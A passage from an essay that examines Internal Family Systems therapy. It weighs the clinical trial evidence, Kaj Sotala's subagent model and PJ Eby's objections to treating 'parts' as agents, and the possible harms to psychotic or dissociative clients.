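The robot example doesn't explain the Self's compassion. Without its fear models and protectors, the robot would be calm, and its curious subagent might even take an interest in an old memory of being burned, but nothing in its design would make it care. People who feel completely safe can also be bored or callous. Sotala could say that humans have a caring subagent that becomes active once the others stop signaling danger, and his sympathetic listener looks a lot like one. But then the Self's compassion would come from a particular subagent, which contradicts his claim that the Self's qualities don't come from any.

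The case of Diane, Schwartz's client with the pessimistic inner voice, suggests that Sotala and Ally et al. may each be half right. The voice's explanation gave her a reason for compassion, but she felt none until her anger was set aside.

Sotala's model also gives no obvious reason for unblending to stop at the Self. He notes that advanced meditators may come to see even the sensations that make up the experience of a self as constructed mental objects. Schwartz's clients stopped earlier, at a state that felt to them like who they really were.

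### The clinical studies

IFS spread much faster than research on it. Brownstone, Hunsicker and Greene (2024), in *Internal Family Systems*, found 45,764 therapists on the Psychology Today website who mentioned using it. They called the evidence base "strikingly small" and cited three studies.

Shadick, Sowell and colleagues (2013), in *A randomized controlled trial of an internal family systems-based psychotherapeutic intervention*, assigned 39 people with rheumatoid arthritis to nine months of IFS and 40 to receive educational material by post. At the end of treatment, the IFS group reported less overall pain and better physical function than the control group. A year later, it still had less joint pain, more self-compassion and fewer depressive symptoms, but there was no lasting benefit for anxiety or disease activity. Patients rated their own pain and mood, while rheumatologists who didn't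 know which treatment each patient had received assessed the disease. The benefits may also have come from nine months of attention, which the control group didn't receive.

*The Efficacy of Internal Family Systems Therapy in the Treatment of Depression* (Haddock, Weiler and colleagues, 2017) reports a harder test of IFS, in which 37 college women were randomly assigned to IFS or to an established treatment, either cognitive behavioural therapy or interpersonal therapy. Depressive symptoms declined in both groups, with no significant difference between them, though a study this small could easily miss one. The third study, by Hodgdon and colleagues, was a pilot with no control group. Schwartz was a co-author, as he was on the arthritis paper. The pilot's trial registration, Justice Resource Institute's *Evaluation of the Efficacy of Internal Family Systems (IFS) Therapy*, describes 16 weeks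 of IFS for adults with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

Most of the newer evidence concerns a programme called PARTS, which combines online IFS groups with individual counselling for people with PTSD. *Online group-based internal family systems treatment for posttraumatic stress disorder* (Comeau, Smith and colleagues, 2024), the first pilot, reported that symptoms fell by 0.9 standard deviations among 15 patients by week 24. *A pilot study of an online group-based Internal Family Systems intervention* (Ally, Tobiasz-Veltz and colleagues, 2025) tested a 12-week version with ten people who also had substance use disorders. Seven completed the final assessments, and both PTSD symptoms and cravings declined. *Efficacy of an Online, Group-Based Internal Family Systems (IFS) Intervention* (Tobiasz Veltz, 2025) pooled before-and-after scores for 76 participants in four such studies and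 found reductions of 0.80 to 1.17 standard deviations across the main groups of PTSD symptoms.

Those are large improvements, but before-and-after scores can't show how much of the change was due to IFS. *A randomized controlled trial of an online group-based internal family systems treatment* (Joss, Comeau and colleagues, 2026) compared PARTS with a nature-based stress reduction programme, assigning 30 patients with PTSD to each. Both groups had 16 weekly group sessions and eight individual ones. Scores on a clinician-administered PTSD scale fell significantly in both groups, with no significant difference between them. The PARTS patients attended more group sessions and were more satisfied with them.

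*Program for Alleviating and Resolving Trauma and Stress 2 (PARTS2)*, Cambridge Health Alliance's registration of the trial, calls the nature programme an "attention placebo", meaning it offers similar time and attention without the methods specific to IFS. The result therefore gives no sign that those methods did anything extra for PTSD. It doesn't rule out a modest advantage, because a trial with 30 people in each group has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.7 standard deviations and will often miss smaller ones. Without an untreated group, the trial also can't show how many patients would have improved without treatment.

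IFS Institute's *New Research Milestone* presents the result more favourably. It calls the reductions in both groups large and points to the better attendance and satisfaction with PARTS, but doesn't mention that the difference in symptoms between the groups was not significant. Better attendance is an advantage, since a treatment can't help people who stop coming. The institute's non-profit partner, the Foundation for Self Leadership, funded the trial, though the institute states that the researchers worked independently.

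Ally and colleagues' November 2026 study comes closest to Sotala's mechanism. It measured self-compassion and decentering, which is the ability to see thoughts and feelings as passing mental events. Of the 30 patients enrolled in PARTS, 24 completed the study. Their PTSD symptoms fell by 0.63 standard deviations, or roughly nine points on an 80-point checklist. The substance-use pilot cites 9 to 12 points as the smallest change that counts as real improvement. The researchers combined decentering and self-compassion into a score for "compassionate awareness", and patients whose scores rose more tended to have larger drops in symptoms. The correlation was −0.47 after allowing for changes in self-critical rumination and emotion regulation.

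Unblending could produce this pattern, but so could recovery from any cause, if people are kinder to themselves when they feel better. The study had no control group. It also measured everything at the same two times, before the programme and two weeks after it, so nobody can tell which change came first. The combined score depends more on self-compassion than on decentering, even though decentering is the part closest to unblending. Ally and colleagues point out that the questionnaires came from mindfulness research and were not designed to measure unblending.

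One of their results doesn't fit well with the idea that compassionate awareness relieves PTSD. Patients with more severe symptoms at the start gained less compassionate awareness, yet their symptoms improved no less. Ally and colleagues suggest that severely traumatised people may find it hard to report good qualities in themselves, or may need longer than 16 weeks. The randomised trial could test the idea better, because its registration lists decentering and self-compassion as secondary outcomes. If unblending is what IFS adds, decentering should have risen more with PARTS than with the nature programme.

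Even that would leave open whether parts exist. All of these studies measured symptoms or people's attitudes to their own thoughts, and a client could improve on both by imagining a fox while learning to face a painful memory. Even if PARTS had clearly beaten the nature programme, the advantage might have come from the imagery or from revisiting the trauma in a safe setting. The lack of a difference doesn't count against parts either, since a correct theory of the mind could still lead to a therapy that is no better than others. Researchers could compare IFS with otherwise identical sessions in which therapists speak only of thoughts and feelings, but that would only test whether thinking in terms of parts helps clients.

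## Whether the parts are really agents

Schwartz sometimes describes parts as people who live inside a person. Sotala takes them to be mental processes that are useful to describe as having aims. PJ Eby, a longtime LessWrong commenter who uses his own methods with clients, thinks that "part" is a metaphor that helps some clients, and that learned rules and built-in reactions actually produce the behavior attributed to parts. He and Sotala argued about this in 2019 in the comments under *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model*, and Sotala came to agree with much of what Eby said.

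### Parts as people

*The Rapid and Dubious Rise of the Internet's New Favorite Therapy* (McAllen, 2025) quotes Schwartz's claim that parts are not "simply metaphors of deeper meaning". Elsewhere he calls them "individuals who exist as an internal family within us". He also reports that when arthritis patients in the 2013 trial questioned their pain, they got answers such as "We're going to cripple you so you can't keep doing this". If parts were really driving the disease, one would expect healing them to have a lasting effect on it, but the trial didn't find one.

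Schwartz hasn't always insisted on this reading. In the first edition of his textbook, he told therapists that they needn't believe parts are internal people, and that many do well treating the idea as a metaphor. He still advised treating parts as people during sessions, because they respond best to that kind of respect.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander describes the literal version in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* (2024). In his invented example, a client who keeps sabotaging her relationships looks inward and finds a snake called Sabby. She is supposed to discover Sabby, not make her up, and then find out whether Sabby will accept a bargain. In the book under review, the IFS therapist Robert Falconer writes that a part occasionally tells the therapist it came from outside the client. Falconer believes such beings are real spirits and explains how to get them to leave. Alexander guesses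 that parts make this claim in fewer than 1% of sessions, and he stresses that mainstream IFS doesn't necessarily share Falconer's belief. But Schwartz wrote the book's foreword, in which he describes having a suicidal client ask "the light" to take such a being away.

Falconer's spirits are a problem for anyone whose belief in parts rests on what the parts say. If Sabby's explanation of herself is good evidence that she exists, then a spirit's claim that it came from outside is equally good evidence for the spirit. Alexander thinks both parts and spirits depend heavily on what people expect to find. In the 1980s, some therapists suggested to traumatised patients that they might have multiple personalities, and many of the patients developed the condition. When therapists stopped talking about it, new cases mostly stopped too. Alexander also noticed that a suspicious number of the possessed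 people in Falconer's book were IFS therapists. He concludes that the mind is unitary in some ways and multiple in others, and that IFS plays up the multiplicity.

Some IFS therapists told Alexander that he had made their work sound too exotic. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Is Going On In IFS?*, he quotes one who calls it "80% Focusing and 20% roleplaying". (Focusing means attending to a vague bodily feeling until words for it come.) This therapist knows a man who visits his former exiles every day as if they were neighbours. The man's friend thinks of himself as a ball of clay, and pinches off a piece when he needs to work with it. Alexander himself gets random syllables, whatever he was last thinking about, or a tiger. McAllen had no more success when Schwartz tried to question the sceptical part of her during their interview, and mostly wondered whether he was waiting for her to say something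 profound.

This variety is easier to explain if the characters are a way of picturing processes that have no appearance of their own than if everyone is born with a family of inner individuals. Both Sotala and Eby could accept the first explanation.

### Dividing an agent into agents

Eby's first objection is that IFS doesn't explain how a person can want something and act to get it. A good explanation breaks a complicated thing into simpler ones, but IFS breaks a person into parts that have goals and can hold conversations and negotiate. Although Eby allows that each part may be simpler than a whole person, it still has the ability that needed explaining.

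Sotala answered that the subagents in his post were only simple learners. Eby then asked what would be left if Sotala couldn't use the word "agent". The answer seemed to be things that "try" to prevent something, and Sotala would still have to explain what "trying" means.

Sotala fell back on his minimal definition of an agent as any set of rules that people can usefully describe in terms of beliefs and goals. By that definition, a thermostat is an agent. In an October 2019 post replying to Eby, he described the same manager in two ways. In the first description, the manager looks out for threats and acts when it finds a sign of one. In the second, the brain has stored an action along with sensory inputs that have come before something bad, and it performs the action when new inputs match the stored ones. He thought the second description just explained how the first was implemented.

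Eby replied that this was his point, because a reduction is supposed to provide the implementation. He's right about that, but Sotala's model doesn't simply explain an agent with smaller agents. The robot's manager runs on vote counts and learned associations, which have no desires of their own.

In Sotala's account, calling the parts agents can help predict what the mind will do. He compares the mind to a parliament, which you can treat as one agent, though its votes are easier to predict if you know which members are making deals. He says the same of the alliance between the robot's manager and its planner, but grants that a purely mechanical description would give the same predictions. The agent description is therefore a convenience, and whether it's worth using depends on how often it misleads people.

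### The thermostat and the ice

Eby thinks that treating parts as agents often misleads people. Someone who believes that a thermostat wants the house to be warm will be confused when an ice cube ends up underneath it. The sensor reads cold, so the heating stays on in a house that is already warm. Similarly, someone who believes that a part wants to keep him safe will expect it to be cleverer and more flexible than it is. Eby compares this to debugging, where a programmer who keeps thinking about what a program is supposed to do has trouble seeing what it actually does.

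Sotala replied that nobody who understands thermostats would make this mistake, just as biologists can say that evolution "selects" a trait without imagining that anyone is choosing. This defends the word well among people who already know the mechanism, but a person with an overwhelming fear of rejection usually doesn't, and the metaphor may be all they have. Sotala also admitted that the metaphor had misled him a little. In the January post, he described each subagent as doing its own reinforcement learning. He later preferred to say that the system as a whole learns which subsystem to activate in which situation.

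You can describe the thermostat as an agent that wants its sensor to read 20 degrees, and still predict correctly what it does when there is ice on the sensor. You can likewise describe the robot's managers as wanting the fear model to stay quiet. But you need to know a good deal about the mechanism before you can pick the right goal.

Eby also complained that you can explain any behaviour by inventing a part that wants it. A rule is less flexible, because you have to say what triggers it and how the person learned it. This seems to me his strongest point against IFS as a theory. His argument about inner critics seems less convincing. People can often disrupt a critical inner voice by making it squeaky or seductive while keeping the words the same, and Eby thinks this would make no sense if the voice came from an agent that wanted to criticise them. But a human critic with a squeaky voice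 would also be easier to ignore, however much he wanted to criticise.

Another commenter, who had written a toy model of subagents, was impressed that parts answer questions in English and that the answers can be startling and true. Eby said this happens to him without any parts, when someone asks him a question and he hears himself give an answer he didn't know he had. Surprising answers are therefore evidence that people know things they can't easily bring to mind, which all sides already accepted.

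### One part per injury

Eby proposes instead that the brain has a limited number of built-in responses, which he calls mental muscles. They include punishing, protesting, defending one's ego, and showing distress to get care. People learn from experience when and how to use each one, much as primates use built-in circuitry to learn which snakes to fear.

On this view, exiles, managers and firefighters don't have to be separate things. Some experiences are so painful that people are unwilling to relive them, even in thought. Any behaviour that keeps these experiences out of mind brings relief, so people learn to do it more. The behaviour might be denial, distraction, or a long-term plan to become so perfect that nobody will ever reject them.

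Sotala answered that this account was too simple, because it wouldn't predict that someone who dreads losing social standing would keep doing things that lower it. IFS does predict this, because it has managers and firefighters working against each other. He said that if people respond one way to avoid a situation and another way once they are in it, we need names for the two responses anyway, and "manager" and "firefighter" will do.

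But Eby pointed out that such contradictions are normal in reinforcement learning, because an immediate reward can outweigh a later harm. He cited a theory of addiction by Lance Dodes, who holds that people feel better as soon as they decide to drink, which may be hours before the first glass. People can also learn from their parents to punish themselves for a habit, and then continue both the habit and the punishment.

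Sotala's point about names doesn't answer Eby's main objection. Eby agreed that there are two kinds of behaviour, but rejected the idea of a new manager for every injury. Suppose someone has 20 painful memories. Sotala's robot would need 20 fear models, each with its own manager, whereas Eby's account would need one set of built-in responses and 20 learned triggers. Both require the same amount of learning, but Eby's needs fewer mechanisms.

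In his October reply, Sotala agreed that innate machinery for each pattern "seems wrong" and that learned rules explain the patterns more easily. He still saw little difference between a dedicated agent and a dedicated set of rules, since even computers have no sharp line between program and data. This reasonably defends his own use of "subagent", but it doesn't support the view that parts are individuals.

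### What reconsolidation can erase

Eby also argued against separate machinery by drawing on the book *Unlocking the Emotional Brain*, by the psychotherapist Bruce Ecker and colleagues. In their account, reconsolidation happens when a person recalls an emotional memory while experiencing something that contradicts it, and the old reaction then disappears. Eby was "pretty sure" that nobody can wipe out a physical skill so easily, which he took as a sign that skills have dedicated storage. He concluded that emotional reactions don't have dedicated storage, since they can vanish.

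He gave an example from his own life. His mother used to yell at him for being too relaxed about important tasks, and he had absorbed the rule that a responsible person gets stressed about anything serious. The better he got at being kind to himself, the worse he felt, because being relaxed broke the rule. Then he imagined a mother who didn't believe in the rule, and who would have told him to work for an hour a day before dinner and show her what he had done. He says his outlook on long-term goals changed instantly.

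This argument counts against the idea that the brain has built-in hardware for each part. It is much weaker against Sotala's managers, which the robot learns. A brain might be able to unlearn them whether they are organised as rules or as small agents. Schwartz can also reply that therapy removes the burden and leaves the part in place. Eby cited no experiment for his premise about physical skills and relied on his own confidence in it.

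Sotala accepted reconsolidation as an explanation of how IFS works. He disagreed with Eby's claim that IFS triggers it only by accident, when a client acting out a negotiation with parts hits on the right contradiction. The second edition of Schwartz's textbook already suggests reconsolidation as a possible mechanism, and Sotala thinks IFS therapists' questions are good at bringing out the prediction behind a reaction. If a part fears that the person will seem impolite, the therapist asks what would be so bad about that, and keeps asking until the answer is a feeling, such as unbearable shame. Recalling the memory calmly then contradicts the prediction that it will always be unbearable. If Sotala is right, the therapist doesn't have to find separate counterevidence for each belief, as Eby did with his imagined mother.

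Sotala applied this to a case from the textbook. Schwartz's client Nina dreaded visiting a graveyard with her grieving mother-in-law, and relied on a part called Superwoman to keep from falling apart. Superwoman made her distant and impatient. Schwartz had Nina ask her parts to stand back and watch while she imagined the visit again. This time the two women cried together, and the real visit went almost the same way. Schwartz attributes the change to the parts learning to trust Nina's Self, while Sotala thinks the imagined visit contradicted a prediction that she needed Superwoman's help.

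Sotala's explanation works equally well if Superwoman is just Nina's name for a habit. So if IFS works through reconsolidation, its successes are not evidence that parts exist. Eby went further and said the success of therapies that never mention parts refutes IFS's account of how people change. Their success does refute the claim that a therapist has to address parts as parts. An IFS therapist could reply that the other therapies heal parts without naming them, but then it's hard to say what result would count as evidence against the existence of parts.

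### Whether a part can change jobs

The theories make different predictions on at least one point. Schwartz's healed protectors often take up new jobs, whereas Eby says that a built-in response can never learn to do anything else. In his view, the distress response can only be on or off, so waiting for an exile to become capable is pointless, and the person has to use a different response to act. Nobody can persuade an inner critic to retire either, because the ability to criticise is permanent, but therapy can change its target. Eby also predicts that people who stop attacking themselves for something become less critical of others who do it.

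Sotala saw less of a difference here. IFS is meant to keep people from getting angry when it would be a bad idea, not to abolish anger, and he thought this was basically the same as changing the rules that set anger off. He's probably right about anger, since Eby can describe anger after IFS as the same response with better triggers.

A critic that becomes an encourager is a better test. Eby would have to say that the criticism stopped and another response replaced it. If so, each change should sometimes happen without the other. Some clients would stop criticizing themselves without becoming more encouraging, and others would learn to encourage themselves but still hear the critic. If a single part has changed jobs, the two changes should usually happen together. Researchers could check this, ideally with clients whose therapists had never suggested a new job for the part.

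### How Sotala's view changed

In the October reply, Sotala said he would now write the January post differently, and he wondered whether to rename the sequence. He still defended IFS as an improvement on the idea of a unified mind. He argued that it's better to think someone is behaving self-destructively because a firefighter is reacting to an exile than to think they are too stupid or irresponsible to behave better. He also considered IFS the best set of techniques he had tried, because it was versatile and fairly easy to learn.

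A few days later, he was less sure even of that. When he paid attention to what he did in practice, it looked more like working directly on memories. His parts had never been much like people, so perhaps what he called IFS had really been coherence therapy, the method in Ecker's book. "I'm just confused about what exactly I have been doing, now," he wrote. This weakens one of his original reasons for taking IFS seriously, that it had worked so well for him.

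Sotala's June 2022 post *My current take on Internal Family Systems "parts"* describes parts as "clusters of beliefs and emotions and values" that become active at different times. It discusses a case from an IFS book about a "confuser" part that distracts a person from unpleasant thoughts. Sotala thinks the person once happened to get confused while feeling uncomfortable, the confusion brought relief, and the brain learned to produce it again. He doesn't think the brain contains a being who wants to confuse the person. His explanation is close to Eby's, apart from the vocabulary.

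Sotala still thought parts could be more than a figure of speech. He suggested that the brain stores a partial snapshot of its state when it first learns such a pattern. If the person was six at the time, the snapshot may include other feelings and ways of thinking from that age, so in a sense a therapist really is talking to a six-year-old part. This was his own interpretation, and it would be hard to test because an adult who was only imagining a child would also speak like one. Eby had already mentioned a simpler possibility, that some memories come back only when a person is in the same state as when they were formed.

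The other idea is that the method works better if people treat parts as real. Someone who feels compassion for a lonely six-year-old brings the experience of being cared about into a memory of not being cared about. This would explain why Schwartz's advice to treat parts as people could be good even if they aren't people. When a reader asked a year later whether his views had changed, Sotala said his model was more detailed but he still agreed with the general picture.

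Sotala now has a professional stake in IFS, since he makes a living as an emotion coach and writer and uses it in his coaching. But in an August 2026 essay on why therapists overrate their own approaches, he recalls once thinking that everyone just needed to learn IFS, and says that it didn't fix even all of his own problems. He also warns that people who learn IFS start seeing everything in the mind as parts, just as people who learn cognitive behavioural therapy start seeing distorted thoughts everywhere. If he is right, reports from trained IFS users are weak evidence that the mind is made of parts.

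### When parts may do harm

Most clients can probably talk to a part without deciding whether it's real. But Brownstone and colleagues warn that splitting the self into parts might be disorganising for people who already have trouble telling what is real. IFS studies have excluded people with psychosis, but Brownstone and colleagues suspect, from what they have seen in hospitals and private practice, that some therapists use IFS with such patients anyway.

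Brownstone and colleagues also worry about dissociation, in which some of a person's memories or states become cut off from the rest. Treatment for dissociative disorders usually proceeds in careful stages and tries to reconnect them. An IFS therapist may instead ask a client to speak as one part at a time and to call that part a firefighter, which could deepen the divisions. They add that former clients have sued IFS practitioners over false memories. They give no figures for any of these harms, so their article justifies caution and research but doesn't show how often IFS makes people worse.

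Several IFS practitioners who commented on the article agreed with at least some of it. Joanne Twombly, who has written a book on using IFS with dissociative clients, called it "majorly concerning" that some people in IFS think the standard method suits every diagnosis and that clients need no coping skills. Sergi Llopart, a psychologist, said IFS had helped several patients who were stuck in another trauma therapy, but he would be very cautious about using it for dissociative identity disorder, bipolar disorder or schizophrenia. Lucie Andersen, who has assisted at many IFS trainings, defended the method, saying that few people fail to respond to it, that severely traumatised clients need to go very slowly, and that people who skip the formal training could use it ineptly. But another commenter, Aleksandra Kłos, said the trainings don't teach therapists how to stabilise a client, which she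 considers necessary for trauma work.

Alexander worries about what patients are led to believe. He thinks IFS is much safer than telling patients they have multiple personalities, because its parts are well-meaning and the Self is in charge. Belief in Falconer's spirits doesn't offer that reassurance. Alexander quotes a former member of Leverage Research, a group in the San Francisco Bay Area that experimented with psychological techniques, who spent months in near constant terror of "demons" that seemed to have come from other members. The group wasn't practising IFS, but the story suggests how badly things can go when people take inner figures for invaders. Leah Benson, a psychotherapist, told McAllen that people learn from the idea of such invaders to treat any destructive thought as "not you" if they can't find a good reason for it.

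Therapists could reduce that risk by presenting parts as a metaphor, as Schwartz's textbook allows. That wouldn't fully answer Brownstone and colleagues' concern, because a client who is losing touch with reality may not be able to keep in mind that the part is a metaphor while speaking as it.
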